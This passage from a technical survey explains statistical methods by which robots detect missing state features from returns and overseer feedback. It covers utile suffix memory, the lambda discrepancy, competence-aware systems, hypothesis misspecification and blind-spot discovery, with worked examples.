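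Tests split states differently depending on what they look for. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) places the work of Chrisman and McCallum alongside later statistical work, including a 2015 method by Jiang and colleagues for choosing between ways of grouping states and a 2020 test of the Markov property by Shi and colleagues. It notes that a representation can lack the Markov property and still allow the best decisions for a particular task. A developer who cares only about approvals can therefore ignore many of the differences that Chrisman's test would find.

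Utile Distinction Memory needs a great deal of experience. McCallum compared it with a simpler method that stores every past step and chooses actions using the stored moments whose preceding steps best match the most recent ones. In two mazes, the simpler method learned a perfect policy in 153 and 74 steps, while Utile Distinction Memory took 2,500 and 1,500. In two other mazes, the simpler method took 238 and 395 steps, and Utile Distinction Memory had not succeeded after 10,000.

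The other weakness is that each split has to bring a detectable benefit on its own. *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs* (2019) gives the example of text made of "ab" and "(ab)" in random order. To predict whether a closing bracket follows "b", a model has to remember whether an opening bracket came before "a". Splitting "a" into two states does not help by itself, because "b" always comes next. Splitting "b" alone does not help either, because the single state for "a" before it doesn't show which copy of "b" applies. Making both splits would solve the problem, but an algorithm that tries one at a time makes neither. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) reports McCallum's related concern that the approach had difficulty with events that affect rewards only many steps later.

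### Utile Suffix Memory

*Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) combines the reward-based test with stored experience. Its algorithm, Utile Suffix Memory, arranges past steps in a tree. The first level of branches sorts them by the latest observation, the next by the action before it, the next by the observation before that, and so on. Each leaf is a state. Branches can differ in depth, so the robot can remember several steps where this helps and only the latest observation elsewhere.

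To decide where it needs more memory, the robot keeps some trial branches below each leaf. In the M-shaped maze, the leaf "corridor" might have trial branches for "arrived by moving south" and "arrived by moving north". The robot compares the returns in a trial branch with those in the leaf above it, for the action that currently looks best. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is

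$$D=\max_x |F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of returns in each group that are no greater than $x$. If $D$ is larger than chance would explain, the trial branch becomes a real one. The test can find differences that a comparison of averages would miss, such as one route that always returns 5 and another that returns 0 or 10 equally often. For approvals coded as 1 and refusals as 0, $D$ is simply the difference between the two approval rates.

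McCallum's test uses some experience twice, because it compares trial branches with a leaf that contains everything in them. *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors* (Brafman and Shani, 2004) instead compares the trial branches with each other, for every action. It also replaces the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a randomisation test, which works well on small samples. The randomisation test shuffles the returns between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. Trial branches can be extended as long as each has at least about 10 stored steps.

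### When the sensors are noisy

Utile Suffix Memory can separate two places that produce the same observation, but it does badly when one place produces different observations. If a robot's sensor wrongly reports a wall, the algorithm stores that step under a different branch of its tree and doesn't use it to update the right one.

Brafman and Shani's version, Noisy Utile Suffix Memory, files each step under several branches, weighted by how likely each branch is to be the right one. It assumes the developer knows how accurate the sensors are. Suppose there are four wall sensors, each right 85% of the time. A step's weight in the branch that matches the readings exactly is the chance that all four are right, 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. Its weight in each branch that differs by one wall is the chance that only that sensor is wrong, 0.85³ × 0.15, or about 0.09. Weights multiply along the remembered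 sequence.

The algorithm uses these weighted steps only to estimate action values. It still uses exactly matching sequences to decide when to split, so the tree keeps the same structure. Brafman and Shani also tried using the weighted steps for the split test, but this gave only slightly more reward and made the tree much larger.

They tested the method in two of McCallum's mazes. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal, -1 for hitting a wall, and -0.1 for each move. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 5,000 steps of each 50,000-step run, averaged over ten runs.

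| Accuracy of each sensor | Maze 1: original | Maze 1: noisy version | Maze 2: original | Maze 2: noisy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| 95% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 85% | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The new version made little difference with accurate sensors, but at the highest noise level it improved reward by 85% in the first maze and 23% in the second. A simpler algorithm that always remembers the last two observations came close in the first maze, with a reward of 0.75 at 85% sensor accuracy, but earned only 0.29 in the second. Even the best method lost nearly half its reward or more when sensor accuracy fell from 100% to 85%, so knowing how noisy the sensors are recovers only part of the lost reward.

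### The lambda discrepancy

The tests described so far look for a useful split one state at a time. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024), Allen, Kirtland and colleagues instead test whether the whole representation needs more memory. They estimate the value of each action in two ways that agree if the representation is Markovian and usually differ if it is not.

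The Monte Carlo estimate is the average return that followed an action. The other estimate, called TD(0), adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next state. TD(0) therefore assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what comes later. A setting λ between 0 and 1 moves smoothly between the two, with TD(0) at one end and Monte Carlo at the other. For observation $o$, action $a$ and value estimates $Q$, the lambda discrepancy is

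$$\Lambda=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a)-Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a)\big)^2\Big]}$$

where the average is over the observations and actions that the robot encounters under its current policy.

Scott works through a small example in *Detecting partial observability in decision processes and improving value with memory*. A robot passes through a red room, a blue room and a second red room, choosing an upper or lower passage in each. It sees only the colour of the room and always takes the upper passage. The lower passage gives 1 point in the first red room, the upper passage gives 1 point in the second, and the blue room gives nothing. Points at each step count half as much as those at the step before.

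From the blue room, the robot always reaches the second red room and earns 1 point on its next move, so the Monte Carlo value of "blue" is 0.5. TD(0) instead uses the estimated value of "red", which covers both red rooms. Because later steps count for less, the first red room gets 80% of the weight and the second 20%. The values of "red" and "blue" then have to satisfy

$$V(\text{red})=0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5\,V(\text{blue}),\qquad V(\text{blue})=0.5\,V(\text{red})$$

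The solution is 0.25 for red and 0.125 for blue.

| Observation and action | TD(0) | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Red, upper passage | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Red, lower passage | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Blue, either passage | 0.125 | 0.50 |

On its way through, the robot meets "red, upper" twice and "blue, upper" once. If the three steps count equally, the discrepancy is √((0.15² + 0.375² + 0.15²)/3), or about 0.25. The discrepancy falls to zero if the robot remembers one extra bit, whether the previous room was blue. The robot can then learn to take the lower passage in the first red room and the upper one in the second.

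Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation comes from only one real state. They also prove that if any policy gives a non-zero discrepancy, almost all policies do. In Scott's example, the discrepancy is zero only if the robot takes the upper passage in red rooms with probability exactly 4/7, so a randomly chosen policy would almost certainly reveal the problem.

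In some environments, no policy produces a discrepancy between the two estimates. In one that Allen and colleagues constructed, a robot sees two colours in turn, and the right choice afterwards depends on whether they belong to the same family. Every observation has an average return of zero under both estimates, although a robot that remembered the colours could do better. Giving the robot almost any random one-bit memory makes the estimates differ.

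The measure shows that the robot needs memory, but not what it should remember. Allen and colleagues therefore train a neural network's memory to reduce the discrepancy while the network learns its task. In four large simulated games, including versions of Pac-Man and Battleship in which the player sees only part of the board, this network performed better than an otherwise similar one trained without the extra objective.

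The same comparison works for approvals if the robot sometimes asks again at the same door. Suppose half the doors are push doors and half are pull doors, and the overseer always approves requests at push doors and always refuses them at pull doors. After a refusal, the robot asks again with probability one half and otherwise leaves. An approval is worth 1. The robot makes one request at each push door and an average of two at each pull door, so a third of its requests succeed and the Monte Carlo value of asking is 1/3. TD(0) gives a second request the same value as any other. Since one third of requests succeed and another third lead to a new request, its estimate satisfies $V=\frac13+\frac13V$, which gives 1/2. If the overseer instead decided each request by a fair coin toss, both methods would give 2/3.

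### Testing a candidate feature on approvals

A robot that does not ask twice can still test whether other information, such as its previous state (as in McCallum's methods) or an unused sensor reading, predicts which requests are approved. McCallum's thesis mentions an earlier algorithm by Chapman and Kaelbling that splits states on individual sensor bits that correlate with differences in estimated value. Approvals are simpler to test than long-run returns because each request gets an immediate answer.

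Suppose a robot has made 40 requests in one state, and the overseer has approved 20. A candidate feature was present for 20 of the requests, of which 17 were approved, and absent for the other 20, of which 3 were approved. The usual test divides the difference in approval rates by its standard error under the assumption that the feature is irrelevant:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)}}=\frac{0.85-0.15}{\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\times\left(\frac1{20}+\frac1{20}\right)}}\approx4.4$$

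Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two approval rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of requests, and $\bar p$ is the overall approval rate. If the 20 approvals had been distributed at random among the 40 requests, a division at least this uneven in either direction would occur about once in 52,000 times.

But a robot with 200 candidate features has 200 chances of a coincidence. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each test has to pass at 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which corresponds to a z of about 3.7. The division of 17 against 3 passes, and would still pass with about 2,500 candidates.

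A division of 13 against 7 gives a z of only about 1.9, which is below even the usual 5% cutoff of 1.96. An exact calculation gives an 11% chance that an irrelevant feature would divide the answers at least this unevenly. The z formula gives 6% because it is only approximate for samples this small. Among 200 irrelevant features, each present for half the requests, about 23 would divide the answers at least this unevenly.

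This failure does not show that the feature is irrelevant. If the true approval rates are 65% and 35%, the expected z grows with the square root of the number of requests and reaches 3.7 after about 150 requests. The developer can collect more requests, or select the 20 or so most promising features and test only those on new data, correcting for 20 tests instead of 200.

Modest sensor noise can hide a real feature, even one that the overseer follows almost perfectly. If the overseer approves 95% of requests at push doors and 5% at pull doors, a sensor that always reads the handle correctly would give about 19 approvals in one group of 20 requests and 1 in the other. If the sensor is right only 85% of the time, the expected approval rates are 81.5% and 18.5%, or about 16 approvals and 4. That split has an exact probability of 0.00036, which just misses the cutoff for 200 candidates.

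The test also assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the 40 requests came from only four doors, ten at each, with approvals at two doors and refusals at the other two. If each door were painted one of two colours at random, paint colour would have a 1 in 8 chance of matching the approvals perfectly. With 200 such readings, about 25 would match, each with a z above 6. The developer has only four independent observations and needs more doors, because more requests at the same four would not help.

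Some overseers' rules depend on a combination of features. An overseer might approve when the robot's direction of travel matches the "in" or "out" sign on the door. If all four combinations are equally common, half the approvals occur with each sign and half with each direction. A search that tests one feature at a time would miss both features, just as one-at-a-time splitting fails with the bracketed text. The robot could test pairs, but 200 features form 19,900 pairs, and with that many tests a division of 17 against 3 would no longer pass, while 18 against 2 would.

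### Features that leave no trace in the history

Suppose the robot makes one request per door, half the doors are push doors, and each door's type is independent of the types before it. Nobody can then distinguish an overseer who approves only at push doors from one who tosses a coin, just as with the log of 1,000 doors that each appear only once. The approval rate is 50% after any history, so Chrisman's batches differ only by chance, no split in the suffix tree is justified, and the lambda discrepancy is zero.

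Allen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a process always enters its look-alike states in fixed proportions, it is equivalent to one with a single state and random outcomes in their place. A robot that can use only its current record and its memory is then right to treat the approvals as random, because no memory would improve its decisions. But a new sensor might improve them a great deal. So when one of these tests finds nothing, the developer learns only that the recorded history does not help, which is weaker evidence of a noisy overseer than it may seem.

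The tests become useful again if the hidden feature persists from one request to the next. Suppose the next door is of the same type as the last 80% of the time, and the overseer makes mistakes on 5% of requests. The approval rate is then about 74% after an approval and 26% after a refusal, a difference the tests would usually detect within 40 requests. If the next door is of the same type only 55% of the time, the rates are 54% and 46%, and the robot needs nearly 600 requests before the expected difference reaches even the ordinary 5% significance cutoff.

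## Finding the missing feature from human feedback

Before a robot can test a candidate feature, it has to decide when to search for one and which to try. Basich and colleagues wrote an algorithm that makes both decisions. It finds states where the robot cannot predict the overseer's answers, then searches the unused sensor readings for one that would improve the predictions.

### Competence-aware systems

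The algorithm runs on what Basich and colleagues call a competence-aware system, which plans with three models. The first describes how the world responds to the robot's actions. The second lists the levels of autonomy and specifies which ones the robot may currently use in each state. The third, which the robot learns from experience, gives the probability that the overseer will approve, refuse, take over or do nothing. The robot may move to a level it is not yet allowed to use only if it first gets a person's permission.

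The robot's competence for an action is the most efficient level of autonomy it could choose if it knew the overseer's true response probabilities. Competence depends on the overseer as well as the robot, so a capable robot with a distrustful overseer has low competence. The robot is level-optimal in a state if it uses that level there, but the level may still be low if the robot lacks a feature.

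### How the algorithm adds a feature

The algorithm assumes that the overseer rarely errs. More precisely, it assumes the overseer is ε-consistent, meaning that they give the same response to the same action in the same situation with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small.

Let $\lambda(\sigma\mid s,a)$ be the robot's estimate of the probability of response σ when it proposes action $a$ in state $s$. The state is **indiscriminate** if, for at least one action,

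$$\max_\sigma \lambda(\sigma\mid s,a)\le 1-\delta,\qquad \varepsilon<\delta<1-\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of possible responses. In words, the robot cannot predict any response with enough confidence. The lower limit on δ keeps ordinary slips from triggering a search. The upper limit is there because the likeliest of $|\Sigma|$ responses always has a probability of at least $1/|\Sigma|$. A **discriminator** is an unused feature, or set of features, that raises the accuracy of the robot's predictions by at least a chosen amount α and does not make any other state indiscriminate.

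The search has seven steps:

1. Pick an indiscriminate state where the robot has tried the action at least *m* times. If there is none, stop.
2. Split all the recorded feedback into a training set and a validation set.
3. In the training set, take the records for that state and action. Calculate the Pearson correlation between each value of each unused feature and each response.
4. Score the features by their strongest correlations, ignoring the sign, and keep the top *k*.
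5. For each one, train a new feedback model that includes it.
6. Compare the new models on the validation set and select the best.
7. If it beats the current model by at least α, add its feature to the state representation and update the robot's plans.

For approvals and a feature that is either present or absent, the size of the *z* statistic from the previous section equals the size of the correlation in step 3 times the square root of the number of requests.

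### The delivery-robot simulation

Basich and colleagues tested the algorithm in ten trials on a simulated robot that delivers packages around a campus. At first the robot recorded only the traffic at road crossings and whether a door was open or closed. The simulated overseer also considered the visibility at crossings, the size of doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. In 5% of cases the overseer picked a response at random. The robot searched for a feature only after at least 30 visits to a state. It used 75% of the feedback for training and 25% for validation, and tested only the top-ranked candidate.

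They also added decoy features. Door colour had no effect on the overseer, but in one building it matched door size perfectly. Whether a street was one-way matched the visibility at its crossing in all but one case.

A simplified example shows how the robot can reject a decoy. The overseer can only approve or refuse a request for permission, so half of the random answers are right by luck and the error rate is 2.5%. Suppose the overseer approves requests at light doors and refuses them at heavy ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Size then has a correlation of 0.95 with approval, and so does colour in the building where it matches size. If half the records come from that building and half from places where colour and size are unrelated, the correlation for colour falls to about 0.48, so the robot chooses size.

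A robot that worked only in the first building could not choose between colour and size. Validation would not help, because the two would match in the held-out records too. To test whether a feature works in new places, a developer would need to hold out a whole building instead of a random quarter of the records.

In the simulation, the algorithm worked much better when deliveries varied. When each delivery had a random start and destination, the robot with the algorithm became level-optimal in nearly 100% of states. It added only features that the overseer used, and its predicted costs came to match its actual costs. A robot without the algorithm improved by only a few percentage points. When every delivery followed the same route, the robot with the algorithm found no feature for crossings, because it met only one crossing, where visibility never changed and so could not correlate with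 anything. It still did much better than the robot without the algorithm, which stayed below 40% level-optimality in the states it visited.

Basich and colleagues report δ as 0.95, which cannot be right because their own upper limit for four possible responses is 0.75. At 0.95, a state would be indiscriminate only if all four responses had probabilities of 5% or less, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 100%. They probably meant that the robot should be at least 95% confident, which would make δ 0.05. That value would suit the simulated overseer, whose usual answer to a request has a probability of 97.5%.

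Thirty visits are too few to reliably test a threshold that close to the overseer's real consistency. If the robot used raw frequencies, two slips in 30 would lower the approval rate to 93% and trigger a search. The robot would then search needlessly in about 17% of the states where it already recorded everything relevant.

*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed number of visits with a probability test. The robot searches for a missing feature only if its records would be unlikely no matter which single answer was right. An overseer with a 5% error rate gives three or more wrong answers in 30 about 19% of the time, so 27 approvals and 3 refusals would not be good evidence of a missing feature. The same overseer would give six or more wrong answers only 0.3% of the time.

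### What the assumed error rate decides

The probability test can reject the combined assumption that a state has one right answer and the overseer rarely makes mistakes. The algorithm then searches for a missing feature, the only other explanation it allows. An overseer who answers at random would also trigger this search, because the assumption about ε rules out frequent mistakes before the robot receives any feedback. The simulations made this assumption true by design, so their success does not show how the algorithm would perform with a less consistent person.

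With such a person, only the validation step can keep the robot from adding a false feature. The 2021 version accepts a feature if the new model's Matthews correlation coefficient is above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than the current model's. The coefficient measures how well predictions match the real responses, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. *Competence-Aware Systems* requires only a positive coefficient, but an improvement of 0.2.

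Suppose the validation set has 10 approvals and 10 refusals, all decided by coin toss, and a useless feature is present in half of the 20 cases. Suppose also that the current model always gives the same prediction, and so scores 0. The feature would pass the 2022 rule about a third of the time and the 2021 rule about 1% of the time. After five searches, each with new data, the chance of having accepted at least one false feature would be about 86% under the 2022 rule and 6% under the 2021 rule. Real validation sets cover many states, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of rule can matter. A developer could avoid most of the problem by having the overseer judge a few of the flagged cases again before the search begins.

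The assumed error rate can also hide a real feature. If the overseer approves 96% of requests in a state, the robot is confident enough never to search for a missing feature, even if all the refusals mark a danger. The definition of an indiscriminate state does not account for how much the robot could gain or lose. Suppose opening a door gains 1 point when it is safe and loses 100 when it is not, and asking a question loses 0.3. By the formula in the section on noise models, the robot should keep asking if there is more than about an 8% chance that the refusals mark a real danger.

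### Rules that depend on two features

A discriminator can be a set of features, but the 2020 algorithm's ranking gives sets no advantage over single features. It scores a set by averaging its members' correlations, so a pair can never score higher than the better of its two members.

This does not matter for many joint rules. Suppose an overseer approves only doors that are both light and push doors, and each property occurs independently at half the doors. Without slips, each feature has a correlation of about 0.58 with approval. The robot can add one feature, notice that half the requests at push doors still fail, and find the other in the next round. But if the overseer approves when the robot's direction of travel matches the "in" or "out" sign on the door, as in the previous section's example, both features have a correlation of zero. The pair also scores zero, so the ranking does not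 favor it.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that some features help only in combination, and suggests searching through larger sets until one works. Its experiments used a standard method called mRMR, which looks for features that are individually informative and do not duplicate each other. This method would also overlook the sign and the direction, but it worked for the paper's simulated drivers. One of them took control of the car at junctions when it was both rainy and dark. That driver's overrides were therefore more common in rain and more common at night, so each feature was informative on its own. In the simulation of driving around a town, the car added only features that the simulated drivers used.

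Basich and colleagues also studied two real safety drivers in a prototype car. They calculated correlations between 11 features in the car's model and three types of override. Most were weak, and they report that none exceeded 0.4 in size, although their table includes −0.549 and −0.410 for the second driver. They take the weak correlations as a sign that the drivers considered things the car did not model. That may be true, but the correlations would also be weak if the drivers combined several of the 11 features or were inconsistent.

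### What the convergence proof requires

Basich and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually leaves no indiscriminate states if the overseer is ε-consistent, the robot keeps encountering every state and action, and every feature the overseer uses is among the robot's available features. The robot can therefore fail if the overseer sees or knows something that no sensor records.

The 2020 proof sketch also includes the incorrect claim that the features behind the overseer's decisions will correlate with the feedback at least as strongly as any others. The sign-and-direction rule is a counterexample. The rule about light push doors would be another if someone had put a green sticker on exactly those doors, because the sticker would have a correlation of 1, compared with 0.58 for each of the real causes. The later proofs don't use this claim, but they rest on the unproven assumption that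 the search will find a discriminator whenever one exists.

Sometimes a robot can use a substitute for a feature it cannot measure. In the 2021 simulation, the overseer considered the number of pedestrians, which the robot could not sense. The robot added the time of day instead and became level-optimal in nearly all states. The 2020 paper warns that such a substitute can cause problems where it does not correlate with the missing feature. For example, a robot that had learned that the campus is quiet in the evening might cross without asking on the night of a concert.

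The 2021 paper also describes a test with a small physical robot. The robot first took the shortest route to its goal and needed help at a pull door. After adding door type to its state representation, it changed its route but still tried another pull door, because it was not yet sure whether the overseer objected to all pull doors or only the first. After another refusal, it took a longer route with only push doors. With so few doors, a feature that identifies the individual door explains the feedback as well as door type does.

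Another limitation is that the algorithm assumes a single overseer who understands what the robot can do. *Competence-Aware Systems* suggests training overseers and giving them standard criteria. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation, extends the model to several operators who differ and whose condition can change. The 2020 paper also proposes an "I don't know" response, which would prompt the robot to gather more information before acting.

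### Corrections that no known feature explains

Basich's robot needs a list of unused features to search. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) starts with a robot arm that has no such list. A person shows the arm how to carry a cup, or pushes the arm while it moves, and the robot infers what the person cares about. Its hypothesis space is the set of preferences it can consider, such as keeping the cup low or away from a laptop. The space is misspecified if the person's real preference is not in it.

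The robot gives each path $x$ a cost $C_\theta(x)$, where θ records how much each known feature matters. It assumes that the person chooses paths with probability

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}$$

Here β works like the rater-reliability parameter in the section on noise models, but Bobu and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the robot's features explain what the person does. The robot estimates θ and β together, and if β is low for every θ, it concludes that a feature may be missing.

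Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height, and the person can carry it at height 0, 1 or 2. The robot considers two possible preferences, one for a low cup and one for a high cup. If the person carries it at height 0 twice, the probability of those choices under a preference for a low cup is 11% at β = 0 and 90% at β = 3, so the robot infers that preference and a high β. Now suppose the person carries it once at height 0 and once at height 2 because they are avoiding something the robot does not record. Under either preference, the probability of those choices is 11% at β = 0 but only 0.2% at β = 3, so the robot infers that β is close to zero.

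A person choosing at random could easily have made the same two choices, so a low β alone cannot show whether the person was careless or the robot lacked a feature. In practice, a moderately noisy person may look different from one whose preference the robot does not represent. When a person gave an imperfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot still favoured the right θ, with a somewhat lower β. When a simulated demonstration perfectly followed a preference that the robot did not represent, no θ stood out and β was at its lowest.

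Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate several preferences. When they avoided the laptop, a feature in the robot's model, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right preference. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the model, β was low.

Two other cases were harder. In one, the robot started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The best path by the robot's measure went straight down and then along the tabletop, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the preference correctly.

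Adding features does not remove the first problem. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive hypothesis space makes it more likely that some wrong preference will fit a given input fairly well, leaving a mismatch small enough to pass for noise. The robot then needs input varied enough that no single wrong preference can explain all of it.

### Separating poor explanations from ordinary corrections

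For physical corrections, the robot needs an estimate of β within moments. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push $u_H$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much effort matters to them. If someone pushes the arm straight towards the table, their push is close to the smallest one that would have lowered it as far, so the estimate is high. If someone twists the cup upright and happens to lower it a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so the estimate is low. This suggests that the person was not trying to change the height. A clumsy push towards the table would also give a low estimate.

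To decide what counts as a low estimate of β, Bobu and colleagues collected corrections from 12 more people. They told these people what to correct, so they knew which corrections involved a feature in the robot's model. Estimates of β were significantly higher for those corrections (p = 0.0017). From this data the robot learned how likely each estimate is when its model includes the relevant feature and when it does not. Ordinary feedback lacks these labels, and what the robot learned from them may not apply to people who push more clumsily than the volunteers.

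The robot then changes its preferences in proportion to the probability that it understood the correction. Without this adjustment, a robot that knew only about height treated attempts to straighten the cup as instructions about height, and its movements began to oscillate. With the adjustment, it mostly ignored those attempts, which kept it from learning something false but left the cup tilted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification instead.

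In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from the robot's model. The learning method significantly affected how far the robot's path strayed from the intended one (p = 0.006), and the effect depended on whether the feature was in the model. Participants rated the two methods differently for unintended learning (p = 0.005), but not for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The last result makes sense, since neither method could learn the missing feature.

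### Asking the person to teach the feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) adds a way to learn the missing feature. If β falls below a threshold after a correction, the robot asks the person for feature traces, in which they move the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, they might start above the laptop and move outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights.

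A neural network learns a value φ(s) between 0 and 1 for each position *s* of the arm and the objects around it. Earlier positions in a trace should have higher values than later ones, so every pair of positions in a trace provides a comparison. The network learns from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses φ as the score and allows for imperfect traces. Training also treats the starting points of all traces as equal in value, and likewise the end points. A trace of 39 positions, the average in one of the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 comparisons among the starting points and among the end points. A few minutes of moving the arm can produce thousands of training examples, though they are far from independent.

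The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero. It then returns to the correction it could not explain and uses it to adjust the weight. The robot learns what the feature is from the traces, and learns how the person wants the feature to affect its behaviour from the correction.

In three tasks with a real robot arm, this method recovered the true preferences more accurately than a network trained on full demonstrations, at every amount of data tested. But it was still vulnerable to false features. The robot's raw data included its joint positions and hand orientation, and accidental correlations between the two made training so difficult that the researchers used only one type at a time.

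Twelve people with technical backgrounds who had not used the method before also tested it. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a cursor. Each gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. The learned features were far more accurate than random ones. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of features taught by experts (p = 0.096), but with only 12 people the study could have missed a real difference. Preferences learned with these features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot.

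However, the researchers told participants which features to teach. In ordinary use, a person may know that an action is wrong without being able to say which feature makes it wrong. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show by moving an arm, and that features with sharp boundaries may be cumbersome to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them. In this version, the robot no longer detects missing features automatically, and the person has to know in advance which ones it needs.

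If the person cannot identify the feature, a developer could give a language model descriptions of the approved and refused cases and ask what distinguishes them. Some suggestions would fit only by chance, so the developer should test each one on cases the model has not seen and correct for the number of suggestions, as in the previous section. A suggested feature helps the robot only if the robot can find out the feature's value at the next door, either from its sensors or by asking someone.

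## Flagging situations when the missing feature cannot be found

Sometimes a robot has no sensor for the feature that matters and no one to tell it the feature's value. It can still learn in which states its actions are sometimes wrong, and ask for help there. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this. Its example is a self-driving car that trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car cannot tell an ambulance from any other large vehicle, so it drives on when it should pull over.

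Retraining the car on this feedback would not solve the problem, because the car can only do one thing in a state that covers both ambulances and vehicles it should drive past. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave its driving policy unchanged and train a second model to estimate how likely each state is to include a situation where the car's usual action is unacceptable. When the estimate is high, the car asks a person what to do.

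A robot that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations would miss such cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot asks for help if several versions of its policy disagree or if it seems unlikely to complete its task. The disagreement test detects unfamiliar situations, but the car has passed large vehicles many times, so the versions would probably agree that it should drive on past the ambulance.

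### What counts as a blind spot

Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the agent takes in state $s$. Let $A(x,a)$ be 1 if the overseer finds action $a$ unacceptable in the real situation $x$, and 0 if they accept it. The state is a **blind spot** if

$$A(x,\pi(s))=1\ \text{ for at least one real situation } x \text{ that the agent records as } s$$

For a robot whose policy is to open every closed door, "closed door" is a blind spot if there is even one closed door that it should not open.

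One valid refusal is therefore enough to prove that a state is a blind spot. Approvals can't prove that a state is safe, however many there are, because the next case that looks the same may be dangerous. Suppose 5% of the large vehicles the car meets are ambulances. The chance of meeting none in 20 encounters is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and it takes 59 encounters to bring that chance below 5%.

The definition does not depend on how often the action is unacceptable or how much harm it does. A car has a blind spot whether it should have pulled over in one encounter out of 10,000 or in half of them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes feedback in which the person also reports how severe the harm is, which would help an agent decide which blind spots are worth asking the person about.

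### Two kinds of noise

Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish two reasons a label may mislead. One is **state representation noise**, which occurs when different situations look the same to the agent. For example, the overseer correctly approves of driving past a lorry, but the agent records the approval for a state that also covers ambulances. This noise adds approvals to blind spots but never adds refusals to safe states.

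**Action-mismatch noise** arises when the overseer demonstrates the task instead of judging the agent's actions. The agent compares each demonstrated action with the one it would have taken and records a refusal if they differ, even when both are acceptable. This puts refusals on safe states. For example, if the overseer changes lanes when the car would have safely stayed in its lane, the car records a refusal.

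The overseer's strictness affects the second kind of noise. If the overseer accepts only the best action, a mismatch nearly always means the agent's action was unacceptable. More mismatches are harmless when the overseer is lenient and accepts many actions.

The researchers compared five kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Who chooses the situations | What counts as a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | Random sampling | The overseer rejects the agent's action |
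| Random, mismatch | Random sampling | The overseer would act differently |
| Demonstration, judged | The overseer, by doing the task | The actions differ and the overseer rejects the agent's |
| Demonstration, mismatch | The overseer, by doing the task | The overseer acts differently |
| Corrections | The agent, until the overseer steps in | The overseer stops the agent |

All five have state representation noise, but only the two mismatch types have action-mismatch noise. With corrections, the agent counts silence as approval.

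### Constraining the noise model

A majority vote handles these labels badly. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, gives the example of a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in the state that includes ambulances, so a majority vote would label that state safe despite the errors.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, described earlier, to estimate how often safe states and blind spots each receive refusals. When the feedback judges the agent's own action, they fix one of these rates in advance. Safe states receive approvals 100% of the time and refusals 0% of the time, so the algorithm has to estimate only the share α of states that are blind spots and the rate *r* at which blind spots receive refusals. One refusal then makes a state a blind spot with certainty. After *n* approvals and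 no refusals, the probability is

$$P(\text{blind spot})=\frac{\alpha(1-r)^n}{\alpha(1-r)^n+1-\alpha}$$

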